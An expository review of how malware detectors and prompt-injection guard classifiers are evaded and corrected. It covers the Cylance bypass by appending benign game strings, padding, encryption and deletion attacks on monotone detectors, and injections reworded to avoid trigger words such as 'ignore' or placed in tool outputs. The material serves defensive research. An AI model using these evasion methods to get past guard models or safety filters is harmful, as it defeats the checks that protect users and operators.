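Ashkenazy and Zini published on July 18 without warning Cylance first, because they did not regard the problem as a software vulnerability. By July 21, the company had changed the scoring on its own servers and was preparing an update for customers' computers. Its announcement, quoted in SearchSecurity's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, lists three changes. Cylance added controls to the parser, which reads a file and extracts its features, to detect manipulation and keep it from affecting the score. It strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight. It also removed the features that were easiest to manipulate.

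Only the last change removes trust, and only for the features that Cylance deleted. The other two keep the trust but limit when it applies. Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020), in *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, draw a similar distinction for software in general. A fix removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, while a mitigation leaves the code in place but makes the flaw less harmful. By that standard, Cylance's last change was a fix for the deleted features, and the other two were mitigations.

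Jonathan Spring and Allen Householder, who co-wrote that paper, also wrote the CERT Coordination Center warning, in which they doubted that the update had eliminated the problem. They expected it to stop the specific text the researchers had used and to make similar attacks more laborious. But they thought the remaining features "almost certainly provide adequate freedom for tampering", and they advised customers to add other layers of protection. They based this on how easily researchers had deceived similar neural networks in image recognition, and acknowledged knowing of no public evidence on whether the structure of program files makes deception harder. CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, likewise says that patches for machine learning systems often fix a vulnerability only partly and have significant drawbacks.

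There is little evidence from after the update. In September, Skylight Cyber reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition, which had therefore remained vulnerable for at least seven weeks. Cylance had told the researchers that the business edition was fixed, but they could not check.

Ashkenazy had predicted that a lasting fix would be slow. A blacklist could quickly block the published text, Ashkenazy told SearchSecurity, but attackers would easily get around it. Removing the bias would require choosing new features, relying much less on text, retraining the model and validating it thoroughly. Three days is little time for that, although Permeh had told Vice that retraining would not take long.

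Ashkenazy also expected the fix to cause more false alarms, because the bias toward games was there "for a reason". If the game's text had been keeping the network from flagging games, deleting those features would bring back some false alarms, unless the exception list or other features prevented them. The press coverage gives no false positive rates from before or after the update, so it isn't possible to tell how the fix affected them.

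### Trusting a file and trusting its features

Cylance could have accepted the game without trusting any of its text. The strictest way is to list the file's hash as trusted. This cryptographic fingerprint depends on every byte of the file, so malware gains nothing by copying the game's text, or even the entire game.

This sensitivity is a weakness when a product blocks files by hash, because changing one byte is enough to get a file past the list. The copy of Mimikatz that scored −852 differed from the original by one byte. Skylight Cyber credits Cylance with catching it and estimates that at least half of competing products would have missed it. A one-byte change also stops a file from matching a list of accepted hashes.

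Hashes depend on sound cryptography. Spring and colleagues mention MD5, an older hash algorithm for which researchers found practical ways to create two files with the same hash. To exploit this, an attacker would have to create both files and persuade the vendor to accept the harmless one. The attacker still couldn't match the hash of an existing game. Modern algorithms have no known weakness of this kind.

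Listing files by hash requires ongoing maintenance, because every update to the game changes its hash and the false alarm can return until the vendor lists the new file. An exception based on features can cover versions the vendor has never seen, but it does so by accepting files that are merely similar.

How much similarity it demands makes a great difference. Cylance's regions measured the distance between a file's features *x* and the center *c* of an accepted family:

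$$d = \sqrt{\sum_i (x_i - c_i)^2}$$

Suppose a malicious file differs from the center by one unit in each of 400 features, so its distance from the center is 20. Copying the game's text makes 300 of those features match. The other 100 still differ, so the distance is 10. If the region has a radius of 5, the file is still outside it and would have to match at least 375 features to get in. By contrast, a score that adds up evidence counts the 300 matching features in full, whatever the other 100 indicate.

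Cylance's network was more complicated than a sum, but enough trusted text could still outweigh everything else in a file. If the researchers guessed correctly about the retraining, Cylance first exempted only files that resembled the game in nearly every respect, then trained its network to treat a file as safer if it resembled the game in just one. Keeping the exception but not retraining the network would have stopped the false alarms on the game without making its text useful to attackers.

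## Malware detectors whose score harmless content cannot lower

The game's text got malware past Cylance's network because harmless features could offset harmful ones. Some malware detectors, called monotone detectors, prevent this. Adding features to a file can never lower its harm score, so an attacker gains nothing by adding harmless material. The drawback is that harmless features can't lower a legitimate program's score either.

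### Why adding features fails

Treat a file as the set of its features, and let *f* be the detector's harm score. The detector is monotone if, for any two files *x* and *x′*,

$$x \subseteq x' \;\Rightarrow\; f(x) \le f(x')$$

Suppose the detector flags every file that scores at least *τ*, and that this includes some malware *x*. An attacker who only adds features ends up with a file *x′* that contains all of *x*, so

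$$f(x') \ge f(x) \ge \tau$$

and the detector flags *x′* too. The proof puts no limit on how much the attacker adds or how much the attacker knows about the detector. It does only cover malware that the detector would have caught in the first place.

One way to build such a detector is to add up the feature scores but ignore the negative ones. Another is to use only the highest score. In the invented example below, each feature has a score, with positive numbers for signs of harm, and the detector flags any total of 2 or more.

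| Program | Sum of all scores | Sum of positive scores | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware with features at +3 and +1 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| The same malware with twelve harmless features added, at −0.5 each | −2 | 4 | 3 |
| Large ordinary program with thirty features at +0.1 and six at −0.5 | 0 | 3 | 0.1 |
| Legitimate remote-support tool with one feature at +3 and ten at −0.5 | −2 | 3 | 3 |

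Both monotone methods catch the padded malware, which the ordinary sum misses. Adding up only the positive scores raises a false alarm on the large program, because its many faint signs of harm accumulate, while taking the highest score does not. But both methods flag the remote-support tool, because its harmless features can't offset its one suspicious feature.

A monotone detector also limits how its maker can correct false alarms. The maker of an ordinary detector could fix the false alarm on the remote-support tool by training on more files like it, which would give the tool's harmless features more negative scores. Those scores have no effect in a monotone detector, so its maker has to either lower the score of the suspicious feature, and miss some malware that has it, or exempt the tool separately, for instance by its hash. Neither fix gives attackers harmless text they can copy to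 lower the score of their malware.

### The first versions and their price

In *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) tested this kind of detector on 1.1 million program files. They first worked out which features an attacker could easily change. For example, importing an extra software library is easy, but removing one that the malware uses may break the malware. They dropped features that attackers could easily change in either direction, such as network addresses, leaving about 100,000 of the original 200,000 features.

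They did keep one sign of harmlessness, a digital signature from a well-known company, but coded it in reverse, so that a missing signature counts as suspicious. Stripping a signature from a file only raises its score, and an attacker would struggle to get malware signed by Microsoft or Dell. A monotone detector can therefore still use a trusted cue, as long as attackers can't add it.

Incer and colleagues trained their detectors on older files and tested them on newer ones, at five dates. The monotone detector caught 61.9% of malware on average, with a false positive rate of 1.0%. An ordinary detector with all the features caught 74.6%, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The researchers call the difference of about 13 points the cost of security, but it reflects both the monotone constraint and the loss of half the features.

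A monotone detector can't avoid some errors that an ordinary detector can. Suppose a legitimate program has every feature of some piece of malware, plus others. A monotone detector must give the legitimate program at least as high a score, so it can't flag the malware without also flagging the legitimate program. An ordinary detector can use the extra features to tell them apart.

*On Training Robust PDF Malware Classifiers* (2019) reports that an ordinary neural network wrongly flagged 0.07% of harmless PDF files, or about 2 of the 2,698 in the test. The same kind of network, trained to keep flagging malware whatever content an attacker inserted, wrongly flagged 1.93%, or about 52. Monotone detectors built from decision trees had similar false positive rates, mostly 1.78%. Training the network only against insertions confined to a single section of the file gave a weaker guarantee but a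 lower rate of 0.59%.

Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks*, made a neural network monotone by forbidding negative weights. They attacked 1,000 malicious files by appending harmless-looking bytes, which got 95.4% of the files past the ordinary network and 0.6% past the constrained one. The constraint lowered accuracy on unattacked files from 94.1% to 89.4%. Almost all of the loss was missed malware, with recall falling from 97.2% to 88.8% while precision barely changed. *Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (2018) applies the constraint to logs of a running program's actions, so that each new line can only raise the estimated probability of malware.

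A developer can avoid much of the loss by running a monotone detector alongside an ordinary one and flagging a file if either does. When Incer and colleagues tried this at the same five dates, the pair caught an average of 75% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%, about the same as the ordinary detector alone. The monotone detector caught 56% by itself, and padding cannot hide those files, though it can still hide the rest.

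Microsoft added monotone models to its Defender antivirus product in late 2018, citing the work of Incer and colleagues. Defender combines their results with those of its ordinary models to reach a verdict. Microsoft said in 2019 that the monotone models detect less malware than the ordinary ones but catch some that the others miss. One of the three monotone models was the only model to block malware on an average of 200,000 devices a month. Microsoft also describes the monotone models as key to preventing attacks like the one on Cylance. The mathematics guarantees only that padding can't lower a monotone model's own score. Defender's verdict also depends on how Microsoft combines the models, and Microsoft does not report testing the game's text against Defender.

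Microsoft's models ignore digital signatures because attackers had impersonated legitimate businesses to obtain trusted certificates for their malware. Incer and colleagues used a list of signers that was harder to get onto. A signer needed at least 100 harmless programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and the researchers checked each name by hand, so a newly created front company would not have qualified.

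### Features that an attacker can only increase

The proof assumes that adding to a file never reduces any feature the detector measures. That assumption fails if the features are proportions. Suppose 10 of a program's 100 function calls (10%) are suspicious. If an attacker adds 900 harmless calls, the count stays at 10 but the share falls to 1%. A detector whose score rises with the share is monotone in its inputs, but the added calls still lower its score.

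Something similar explains the 0.6% of files that got past Fleshman and colleagues' constrained network. The network took inputs of a fixed length, so the software filled the end of each short file with a special padding value. Malicious files in the training data were smaller on average, so the network had learned to treat padding as weak evidence of malware. Appending anything to a file, even random bytes, replaced some of the padding and removed some of that evidence.

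*Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (Gimenez, Sivaprasad and Fritz, 2025) defines a detector as robust if no sequence of changes that an attacker can make to a program turns a flagged program into an accepted one. A detector is guaranteed to meet this definition if those changes never reduce any feature and the score never falls when a feature increases.

They also prove a converse, that any robust detector amounts to a monotone detector working on suitably transformed features. This is because, if no allowed change can turn "harmful" into "harmless", the verdict itself is already a quantity that the attacker can only raise. Looking for a robust detector is therefore the same as looking for good features of this kind, but the proof doesn't provide a way to find them.

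Their framework, ERDALT, tries to learn such features from examples of attacks. Suppose an attacker replaces one function call with an equivalent one. The count of the first call falls by one and the count of the second rises by one, so neither count is safe to use. Their sum doesn't change, so a detector can use that instead. ERDALT looks for combinations like this in three steps:

1. It compares programs before and after known attacks and records each change in the features as a list of numbers, *δ*.
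2. It trains a linear layer *L*, which forms weighted sums of the features, so that *L*(*δ*) is never negative for any recorded change.
3. It passes the results to a monotone neural network, which produces the score.

If an attacker makes *n* of the recorded changes, turning a program with features *φ* into one with features *φ′*, the effects add up because *L* is linear:

$$L(\varphi') - L(\varphi) = \sum_{j=1}^{n} L(\delta_j) \ge 0$$

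The score has not fallen, because none of the inputs to the monotone network has fallen. The proof depends on each change altering the features by the same amount in every program, and on the training data including all the changes an attacker might make. The guarantee does not cover kinds of change missing from the training data, so the researchers call ERDALT only "empirically robust".

The researchers trained their detectors on 12,000 malicious and 12,000 harmless Windows programs, then tested them on 4,611 other harmless programs and 55,000 malicious ones from families absent from the training data. For each detector, they ran eight automated attacks on 200 malicious programs that it had flagged, with a minute for each attack. Most of the detectors below used EMBER, a standard set of several thousand features, and the others used 40 features that the researchers picked because attackers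 would find them hard to reduce.

| Detector | Features | AUROC | Malware that resisted all eight attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | EMBER | 0.916 | 82.0% |
| Monotone neural network | EMBER | 0.874 | 71.5% |
| ERDALT | EMBER | 0.930 | 96.0% |
| ERDALT, also trained on attacked files | EMBER | 0.855 | 100% |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | EMBER, without features that known attacks had reduced | 0.952 | 100% |
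| Ordinary neural network | 40 hand-picked | 0.899 | 100% |
| Monotone neural network | 40 hand-picked | 0.690 | 100% |

The monotone network was easier to evade than the ordinary one when both used the EMBER features. Some of those features are histograms, which record proportions. Adding content can lower a proportion, so the constraint did not guarantee that harmless content couldn't lower the score, and it also reduced accuracy. The guarantee held with the hand-picked features, but the AUROC was 0.690, not far above the 0.5 of random guessing.

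ERDALT did much better than either monotone network, but the random forest, which is not monotone, beat it on both measures. Removing the features that attacks had reduced was enough to stop all eight attacks in the test. However, when none of 200 files gets through, the true evasion rate for the same attacks could still be as high as about 1.5%, and an attacker with more than a minute might do better.

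### Keeping only the strongest evidence

MalSets, an Android malware detector from *More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026), gets closer to the accuracy of ordinary detectors. Detectors commonly describe an Android app by a list of text strings, such as the permissions it requests and the functions it calls. MalSets treats each string as a separate item and uses multiple-instance learning, the method that Jorgensen and colleagues applied to segments of email.

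A general-purpose text encoder turns each string into a list of numbers, and a small neural network converts those into 200 values. For each of the 200 positions, MalSets keeps only the highest value that any string in the app produces. The final score is a weighted sum of these maximums:

$$r_j(S) = \max_{s \in S} \varphi_j(s), \qquad f(S) = \sum_j w_j\, r_j(S) + b, \qquad w_j \ge 0$$

Here *S* is the app's set of strings and *φ<sub>j</sub>*(*s*) is the value of string *s* at position *j*. Adding strings can raise a maximum but not lower it, and since no weight is negative, the score can't fall. Both the maximum and the constraint on the weights are necessary. Without the constraint, some positions count as evidence of harmlessness, and an attacker can lower the score by adding strings that raise those positions.

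The data were 224,965 apps from Google Play, dated 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malware. The researchers trained each detector on the apps from 2021 and reported results for the 30 months from July 2022. To simulate a human analyst's work, they gave each detector the correct labels for 400 new apps every month, usually those it had classified with the least confidence, and retrained it.

Five attackers then added up to 100 fragments of code from legitimate apps to each malicious app that a detector had flagged. Two chose fragments at random, two used the detector's responses to guide their choices, and one had full knowledge of the model. Their success rates ranged from 31.7% to 96.5% against the version of MalSets without the weight constraint, and were zero against MalSets itself. The researchers calculated how each fragment would change an app's features rather than building every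 modified app, but the zero success rate follows mathematically from the weight constraint.

The monotone constraint worsens detection on unmodified apps. The table gives F1 scores, which combine precision and recall into one number, for four kinds of detector with and without the constraint.

| Kind of detector | F1, ordinary version | F1, monotone version | Loss in points | Share of F1 lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
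| Linear model | 30.5 | 23.6 | 6.9 | 23% |
| Boosted decision trees | 38.1 | 23.9 | 14.2 | 37% |
| Standard neural network | 37.5 | 13.1 | 24.4 | 65% |
| MalSets design | 48.1 | 38.4 | 9.7 | 20% |

Of the twelve existing detectors in the comparison, the best ordinary one scored 43.6 and the best monotone one 23.9. MalSets reduces that gap from 19.7 points to 5.2, mainly because it starts from a better design. The monotone constraint still lowers its score by 9.7 points, more than it lowers the linear model's. The claim that MalSets loses the least is true only when the loss is measured as a share of F1.

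Herzog and colleagues attribute part of the improvement to vocabulary. Earlier detectors recognized a fixed list of strings, 10,000 in this comparison, and ignored all others. But 85% of the distinct strings in the test period had never appeared in the training year. With the fixed list, 32% of the malware had features that all appeared in some legitimate app that also had others, so a monotone detector could not flag the malware without also flagging the app. The text encoder can handle any string, and with all strings included, this share fell to 3%.

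The larger vocabulary helped less than one would expect from those percentages. It raised the monotone version's F1 score from 35.0 to 38.4, but it raised the unconstrained version's from 42.9 to 48.1, so the gap between them grew. With a fixed list of 100,000 strings, the monotone version scored 38.6, slightly more than with the open vocabulary, even though 14% of the malware was still indistinguishable in this way. There must therefore be other reasons why malware and legitimate apps are hard to separate when harmless evidence doesn't count.

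The comparison reverses under attack. Against the fully informed attacker, the unconstrained version's F1 score fell from 48.1 to 2.3, while MalSets stayed at 38.4. Retraining on the attacked apps raised the unconstrained version's score to 36.7, but only to 30.3 when the attacker also tried to keep those apps from being selected for labeling. Frequent retraining can therefore recover much of the performance lost to an attack, as it did for Lowd and Meek's spam filters, but in these tests the retrained version never overtook the monotone detector.

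### Removing, moving and hiding harmful features

The guarantee does not cover attackers who remove harmful features, and a monotone detector may be more exposed to them because those features are its only evidence. In the PDF study, the researchers calculated how much malware a detector was certain to catch after an attacker deleted any one main section of the file. The ordinary network was certain to catch about 90%, but the monotone detectors under 9%. These are guaranteed minimums, so real attacks might do less damage.

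Deleting part of a malicious file often breaks it, which gives the defender some protection. But when the researchers combined deletion with moving the harmful code elsewhere in the file, they got all the test malware past a monotone detector while changing no more than ten features. Another detector, which they had trained against both insertions and deletions, still caught 44% after three weeks of attack. Its false positive rate was 1.89%, about the same as the monotone detectors' rate.

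Attackers can also evade these detectors by hiding the harmful code. In a contest Microsoft held in 2020, five attackers tried to get 50 pieces of malware past three detectors. *Against All Odds* (Quiring, Pirch and colleagues, 2020) describes the winning detector, which flagged a file if any of its components did. One component was a monotone model that used absolute counts, because proportions would have let attackers dilute the evidence. An attacker who added content from harmless files got nothing past the system, but a team that encrypted the harmful code succeeded with all 50 samples. Encryption replaces the features that the detector was looking for, so the proof no longer applies. The system had several other defenses against padding, so the first attack's failure can't be credited to the monotone model alone.

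Monotone detectors are also vulnerable to tampering with their training data. Herzog and colleagues note that an attacker could add malicious features to harmless apps that later enter the training set. The detector could then learn to treat those features as weaker evidence of harm. The proof does not rule this out, because it applies only to a detector whose training is finished.

### Why the guarantee does not carry over to language

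Spam is the easiest kind of text to treat this way, because an advertisement with a news article added is still an advertisement. Fleshman and colleagues trained spam filters on two public collections of email and tested them against an attacker who knew all the word weights. Adding four to seven words to each message got all the spam past the ordinary filters. Filters without negative weights were immune to this attack, but accuracy on unaltered mail fell from 96.5% to 82.6% on one collection and from 99.7% to 93.6% on the other. On the first collection, the share of flagged messages that were legitimate rose from 2.6% to 8.8%.

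The constraint makes sense for malware because adding unused code to a program does not change what the program does, but adding words to a request to an AI system can change what the user is asking for. "Write a phishing email" is a harmful request. "Explain why nobody should write a phishing email" is not, but it contains every word of the first request, so a detector that is monotone in words and flags the first must also flag the second. Such a detector would produce false alarms on warnings, quotations and questions about harm, and its maker could not correct them by teaching it to take the surrounding words into account.

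MalSets evaluates each string separately, so adding one string leaves the values of the others unchanged. A guard model that is a language model represents each word based on the words around it, so an added sentence can change how it represents the original request. Scoring each sentence separately and keeping the highest score would only partly solve this, because words added inside a sentence could still lower its score, as in the segmented spam filter. A request split across several innocuous sentences might also go undetected.

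*Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting* (2023) describes erase-and-check, a method with a more limited guarantee. It deletes up to a fixed number of tokens (words or pieces of words) from a prompt in many different ways, runs a safety filter on each shortened version, and flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker has added no more than that number of tokens to a harmful request, one of the shortened versions is the original request, so the method catches the padded prompt whenever the filter would have caught the original.

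The guarantee ends once the attacker adds more text than the method can delete, and the number of versions to check grows quickly if the additions are in several places. For a prompt of 100 tokens and deletions of up to 20, that number is on the order of 2,000 for a single added block and 4 million for two. Deleting words can also change a prompt's meaning. Without its first four words, "Explain why nobody should write a phishing email" becomes a harmful request, so the method would flag this harmless prompt even if its filter judged every version correctly.

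## Prompt-injection detectors corrected for false alarms

Guarantees of this kind are hard to get for language, so makers of text detectors usually fix false alarms by adding harmless training examples. Work on prompt injection shows most clearly how this affects a detector. Prompt injection is text placed in an AI system's input to make the system follow instructions that its operator or user did not intend. A user may type the text, or an AI agent may come across it in an email or web page while working on a task.

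Many developers screen inputs with a small classifier, which can take about 15 milliseconds, whereas a large language model may take seconds. These classifiers tend to flag harmless inputs that contain words common in attacks, an error known as over-defense.

### How "ignore" became a warning sign

Many injections tell the model to ignore its earlier instructions, so detectors learn to treat the word "ignore" as a sign of an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) gives the example of a programmer asking whether to ignore a warning in some code. ProtectAI v2, then one of the best open detectors, classified the question as an attack.

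To measure this tendency, Li and Liu built NotInject, a test set of 339 harmless sentences. They looked for words that ranked much higher by frequency in a collection of attacks than in one of ordinary prompts. GPT-4o-mini, a language model from OpenAI, removed irrelevant words, and three people with security expertise rated the rest, which left 113 trigger words. GPT-4o-mini then wrote 113 sentences with one trigger word, 113 with two and 113 with three. It also checked the sentences for harmful content, and the researchers reviewed them by hand.

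The table shows the results from 2024. The last column is an average over two collections of attacks, PINT and BIPIA.

| System | False alarms on NotInject | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Guard (Meta) | 99.1% | 97.1% |
| Deepset | 94.7% | 91.5% |
| Fmops | 94.4% | 93.5% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 43.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o | 13.3% | 79.1% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 53.2% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 28.3% |

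More trigger words generally meant more false alarms. ProtectAI v2 flagged 23.9% of the sentences with one trigger word, 52.2% of those with two and 54.0% of those with three.

The first Prompt Guard flagged every sentence that contained three trigger words. In *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2026), its successor, Prompt Guard 2, flagged only 11.5% of such sentences. The rate for Lakera Guard, a commercial product, rose from 20.4% in an earlier study to 58.5% in this one, although the two studies may have configured it differently.

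Li and Liu compare the scores with random guessing, which would get half the sentences right. That baseline isn't very informative, because every sentence in NotInject is harmless, so a detector that accepts everything would get a perfect score. Llama Guard 3, a general safety guard, wrongly flagged one sentence but missed more than 70% of the attacks.

### The InjecGuard correction

Li and Liu also trained their own detector, InjecGuard, and corrected it in four steps:

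1. They trained a first version on 20 public datasets, plus 435 generated attacks in 17 formats, such as emails, JSON data and log files.
2. They gave this version every token in its vocabulary, one at a time. A single word or piece of a word can't be an attack, so any token that the detector flagged was one it had wrongly learned to distrust.
3. GPT-4o-mini wrote 1,000 harmless sentences using random combinations of one, two or three of these tokens, and a language model screened the sentences for harmful content.
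4. They added these sentences to the training data as harmless examples and retrained the detector from scratch.

They also tried generating 500 and 2,000 sentences. The first row below is the detector before the correction, and the row for 1,000 sentences is the final InjecGuard.

| Harmless sentences generated | False alarms on NotInject | False alarms on other harmless prompts | Attacks caught |
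|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.7% | 18.6% | 76.0% |
| 500 | 25.4% | 17.8% | 80.6% |
| 1,000 | 12.7% | 14.3% | 77.4% |
| 2,000 | 7.4% | 14.0% | 71.1% |

With 1,000 sentences, the correction removed almost two-thirds of the false alarms on NotInject, and the detector caught slightly more attacks than before. This supports the method's name, "Mitigating Over-defense for Free". But using too many sentences weakened detection, as the share of missed attacks rose from 19.5% with 500 sentences to 28.9% with 2,000. The researchers chose 1,000 because it gave the best average on these same tests, which makes the result look somewhat better than it would on new data.

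The log-odds weights suggest why a moderate correction might not weaken a detector. Suppose a trigger word appears in 20% of attacks and 2% of harmless examples, so its weight is +2.3. If the developer adds harmless sentences containing the word until it appears in 20% of harmless examples, the weight falls to zero. At 40%, the weight is −0.7 and the word becomes a trusted cue. InjecGuard is a neural network, so this is only a rough guide, and it isn't known whether any of its trigger words became trusted cues.

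The choice of method also affects how many attacks a detector catches. Li and Liu tried an older technique for reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts, which lowered the false-alarm rate on NotInject to 13.3%, nearly the same as with their own method. But the share of attacks the detector caught fell from 76.0% to 65.5%.

Both sides of the before-and-after comparison have limits. GPT-4o-mini wrote the correction sentences and the NotInject sentences from the same prompt, so the false-alarm test was unusually close to the new training data. The attack score came from two collections. One of them, BIPIA, also supplied 1,116 of the training examples, and neither was designed to imitate the harmless sentences that the correction added.

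### Harmless text that the correction did not reach

A correction can work very well on the kind of text its makers wrote but much less well on text from elsewhere. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained a detector based on DeBERTa, the small language model that InjecGuard also uses. The detector wrongly flagged only 1.2% of harmless prompts in ordinary test data. When the harmless prompts were about security, AI instructions and similar subjects, it flagged 48.1% of the 600 that the researchers had written for the purpose and 31.4% of 872 from public collections of conversations and instructions.

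Shire and Kim retrained the detector with 419 harmless examples that used security vocabulary. The false-alarm rate fell to 0.1% on the prompts they had written but stayed far above the 10% target on the public prompts. Performance on ordinary test data, including attacks, did not get measurably worse. InjecGuard's 12.7% false-alarm rate on NotInject may therefore understate how often it flags harmless prompts from real users.

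Before the correction, changing the threshold did not solve the problem either, because no threshold kept false alarms on the public prompts to 10% while preserving good overall accuracy. In one training run, the detector assigned an attack probability above 0.9 to about a third of all the harmless security-related prompts, so many of its mistakes were far from borderline.

Defenses also learn shortcuts that don't involve vocabulary. Li and colleagues studied separate detectors as well as language models trained to resist injections. They put two harmless questions from a general-knowledge test in one prompt. A Llama 3 model trained with a defense called StruQ refused 6% of the first questions and 90% of the second ones. Without that training, the model refused 0.5% and 4%. Attacks tended to come late in the prompt in StruQ's training data, and the model had apparently learned to treat whatever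 came there as an attack.

Li and colleagues tested three of the separate detectors on NotInject sentences with the trigger words removed. ProtectAI v2's false-alarm rate fell from 53.9% to 23.8%, but Deepset's barely changed, from 87.6% to 86.7%. A correction aimed at individual words would probably help ProtectAI v2 much more than Deepset. These experiments used only harmless inputs, so they don't show which attacks the same defenses miss.

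### What a clean NotInject score leaves out

Newer guard models raise few false alarms on NotInject. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, September 2026) compared eight guards on the benchmark's 339 sentences. ShieldGemma and the researchers' own LLaDA-Guard flagged none, Granite Guardian flagged 20 (5.9%), and the other five flagged between one and five each.

Most of these models detect harmful content, such as violence or hate speech, rather than prompt injection. There is less reason to expect them to flag text for containing NotInject's trigger words, so the comparison doesn't establish that makers of injection detectors have solved over-defense.

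A guard can also raise few false alarms simply because it seldom flags anything. In the same study, the smallest and largest versions of ShieldGemma had average F1 scores of about 35 on tests of harmful content, compared with 85 for LLaDA-Guard. The middle version scored 75, and Lek and colleagues don't say which version they ran on NotInject. In *LongPIBench* (2026), a test of injections in long documents, one DeBERTa-based detector raised no false alarms on paper reviews, résumés or email summaries, but it missed every attack in all three.

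### Tool outputs, logs and error messages

Much of what an agent's detector reads is tool output, such as database records, calendar entries and short confirmations from other software. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors on such outputs. Liu ran the correct sequences of tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench, first without attacks, so that every output was harmless, and then with published attacks inserted into the data.

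The first two columns of numbers below show false alarms at each detector's default threshold. For the last two, Liu set the threshold so that each detector flagged 1% of harmless outputs.

| Detector | False alarms, AgentDojo | False alarms, τ-bench | Attacks caught, AgentDojo | Attacks caught, τ-bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 29.5% | 11.0% | 2.1% | 52.7% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 30.1% | 66.9% | 0.5% | 10.1% |
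| Prompt Guard 2 (larger version) | 0.6% | 0.0% | 69.4% | 57.9% |
| Horizon-Labs | 0.0% | 0.7% | 82.2% | 100.0% |

PIGuard is a later release of InjecGuard, and the two gave identical scores on every input Liu tried. The correction did not prevent false alarms on tool outputs. PIGuard gave the highest possible attack score to a message confirming a password change, and its false alarms would have interrupted 59.8% of the AgentDojo tasks.

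The format of the tool outputs caused some of the false alarms. AgentDojo labels each piece of data with a field name. When Liu removed these names from a set of outputs, PIGuard's false alarm rate fell from 20.0% to 6.7%, and PIGuard still caught nearly three-quarters of the attacks. The original training may also have contributed, because all 435 examples that Li and Liu generated in special formats were attacks. Adding these examples to the training data raised the share of attacks caught from 70.2% to 76.0%, but also raised the false alarm rate on NotInject from 24.8% to 35.7%. Neither study tested whether the examples also caused the false alarms on tool outputs.

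Raising PIGuard's threshold to reduce false alarms would make it miss far more of the AgentDojo attacks. It caught nearly three-quarters of them at the default setting, but only 2.1% at the threshold that allowed 1% false alarms. At the same false alarm rate on BIPIA, which had supplied some of its training data, it caught 95.1%. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) cites a comparison of seven defenses in which PIGuard was the best, although it still let through 15% to 21% of attacks.

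Horizon-Labs did well on both benchmarks without training on their attacks. Its training data included other injections planted in documents and tool responses, the same kind of format the benchmarks use. Liu concludes that a detector works on inputs whose format resembles its training data, and that recognizing an attack's text helps little when the surrounding format is new.

The detector Sheltron accepts a label stating where a text came from. Labeling the τ-bench outputs as tool results instead of giving them a general label cut false alarms from 85.6% to 4.4%. The label works as a trusted cue, but the developer's software sets it, so an attacker who controls only the text can't add it. With false alarms held at 1%, the tool-result label lowered the share of attacks caught from 30.3% to 20.1% on AgentDojo but raised it from 92.3% to 95.2% on τ-bench.

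Technical prose also causes false alarms. *Securing AI Agents Against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025) attributes most of its system's false alarms to text that resembles instructions, such as documentation of system commands. A detector in *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) often misclassified discussions of instructions or security as attacks. *Demystifying Detectors Guarding Agent Skill Hubs* (2026) examined tools that screen skills, which are add-on packages for agents. Access to passwords, configuration files or other local data triggered 36% of the false alarms, and the tools also wrongly flagged commanding or authoritative wording as injections.

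Error messages and logs often contain commands, file names and urgent instructions, so detectors might flag them too. There appear to be no published measurements of false alarms on either format, or of attacks that detectors miss because the format looks routine. Li and Liu put 23 attacks in log-file format into their training data but give no separate results for logs.

### Attacks in ordinary wording

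Several studies have tested attacks that resemble legitimate text, but none compared a detector before and after a correction. In *CAPTURE*, Kholkar and Ahuja (2025) created attacks for six kinds of assistant, including ones for shopping, travel and Python programming. Each attack began with an ordinary request to the assistant, and GPT-4o reworded the transition to the harmful part to avoid common trigger words. The harmless test prompts had a similar structure but contained trigger words from NotInject.

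ProtectAI v2 missed between 15% and 31% of the attacks, depending on the assistant, and flagged between 27% and 82% of the harmless prompts. InjecGuard's results would matter more, because its makers had corrected it for false alarms, but the results are hard to believe. For five of the six assistants, it supposedly missed at least 98% of the attacks and flagged at least 98% of the harmless prompts. Reversing its verdicts would make it almost perfect, so the labels were probably swapped in the evaluation. The results for Fmops are similarly doubtful, because Kholkar and Ahuja report that it flagged nothing, whereas Li and Liu found that it flagged nearly everything.

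InjecGuard's figures for the Python assistant are more plausible. It flagged 0.9% of the harmless prompts and missed 35.7% of the attacks. But without results for the uncorrected version, we can't tell whether the correction contributed to those misses.

Kholkar and Ahuja also trained detectors, called CaptureGuard, on their own harmful and harmless examples. In tests for three of the assistants, the detectors missed at most 0.15% of the attacks and flagged at most 2.05% of the harmless prompts. They did worse on outside tests. They flagged 21.0% of the harmless prompts in NotInject and caught 54.8% of the attacks in BIPIA, while InjecGuard flagged 12.7% and caught 68.3%.

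A detector trained only on the new examples could learn that trigger words indicate harmless text, because the harmless examples contained these words and the attacks avoided them. CaptureGuard's training also included older attacks that use trigger words, which should counteract this, but the researchers did not test for the effect. Using harmless examples and attacks that share the same vocabulary and differ only in intent would avoid the problem.

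Shire and Kim tested attacks phrased in the vocabulary of medicine, law, finance and computer code. One of their detectors, based on the small language model DistilBERT, caught at least 99% of the attacks in the first three fields but only 43.5% in code. It flagged only 2.9% of harmless code, so measuring false alarms alone would not have revealed the problem. A simpler detector that counted words and word pairs caught 91.6% of the code attacks after training on the same data. Neither detector had been corrected for false alarms, so the weakness came from ordinary training, as it did in the spam filters.

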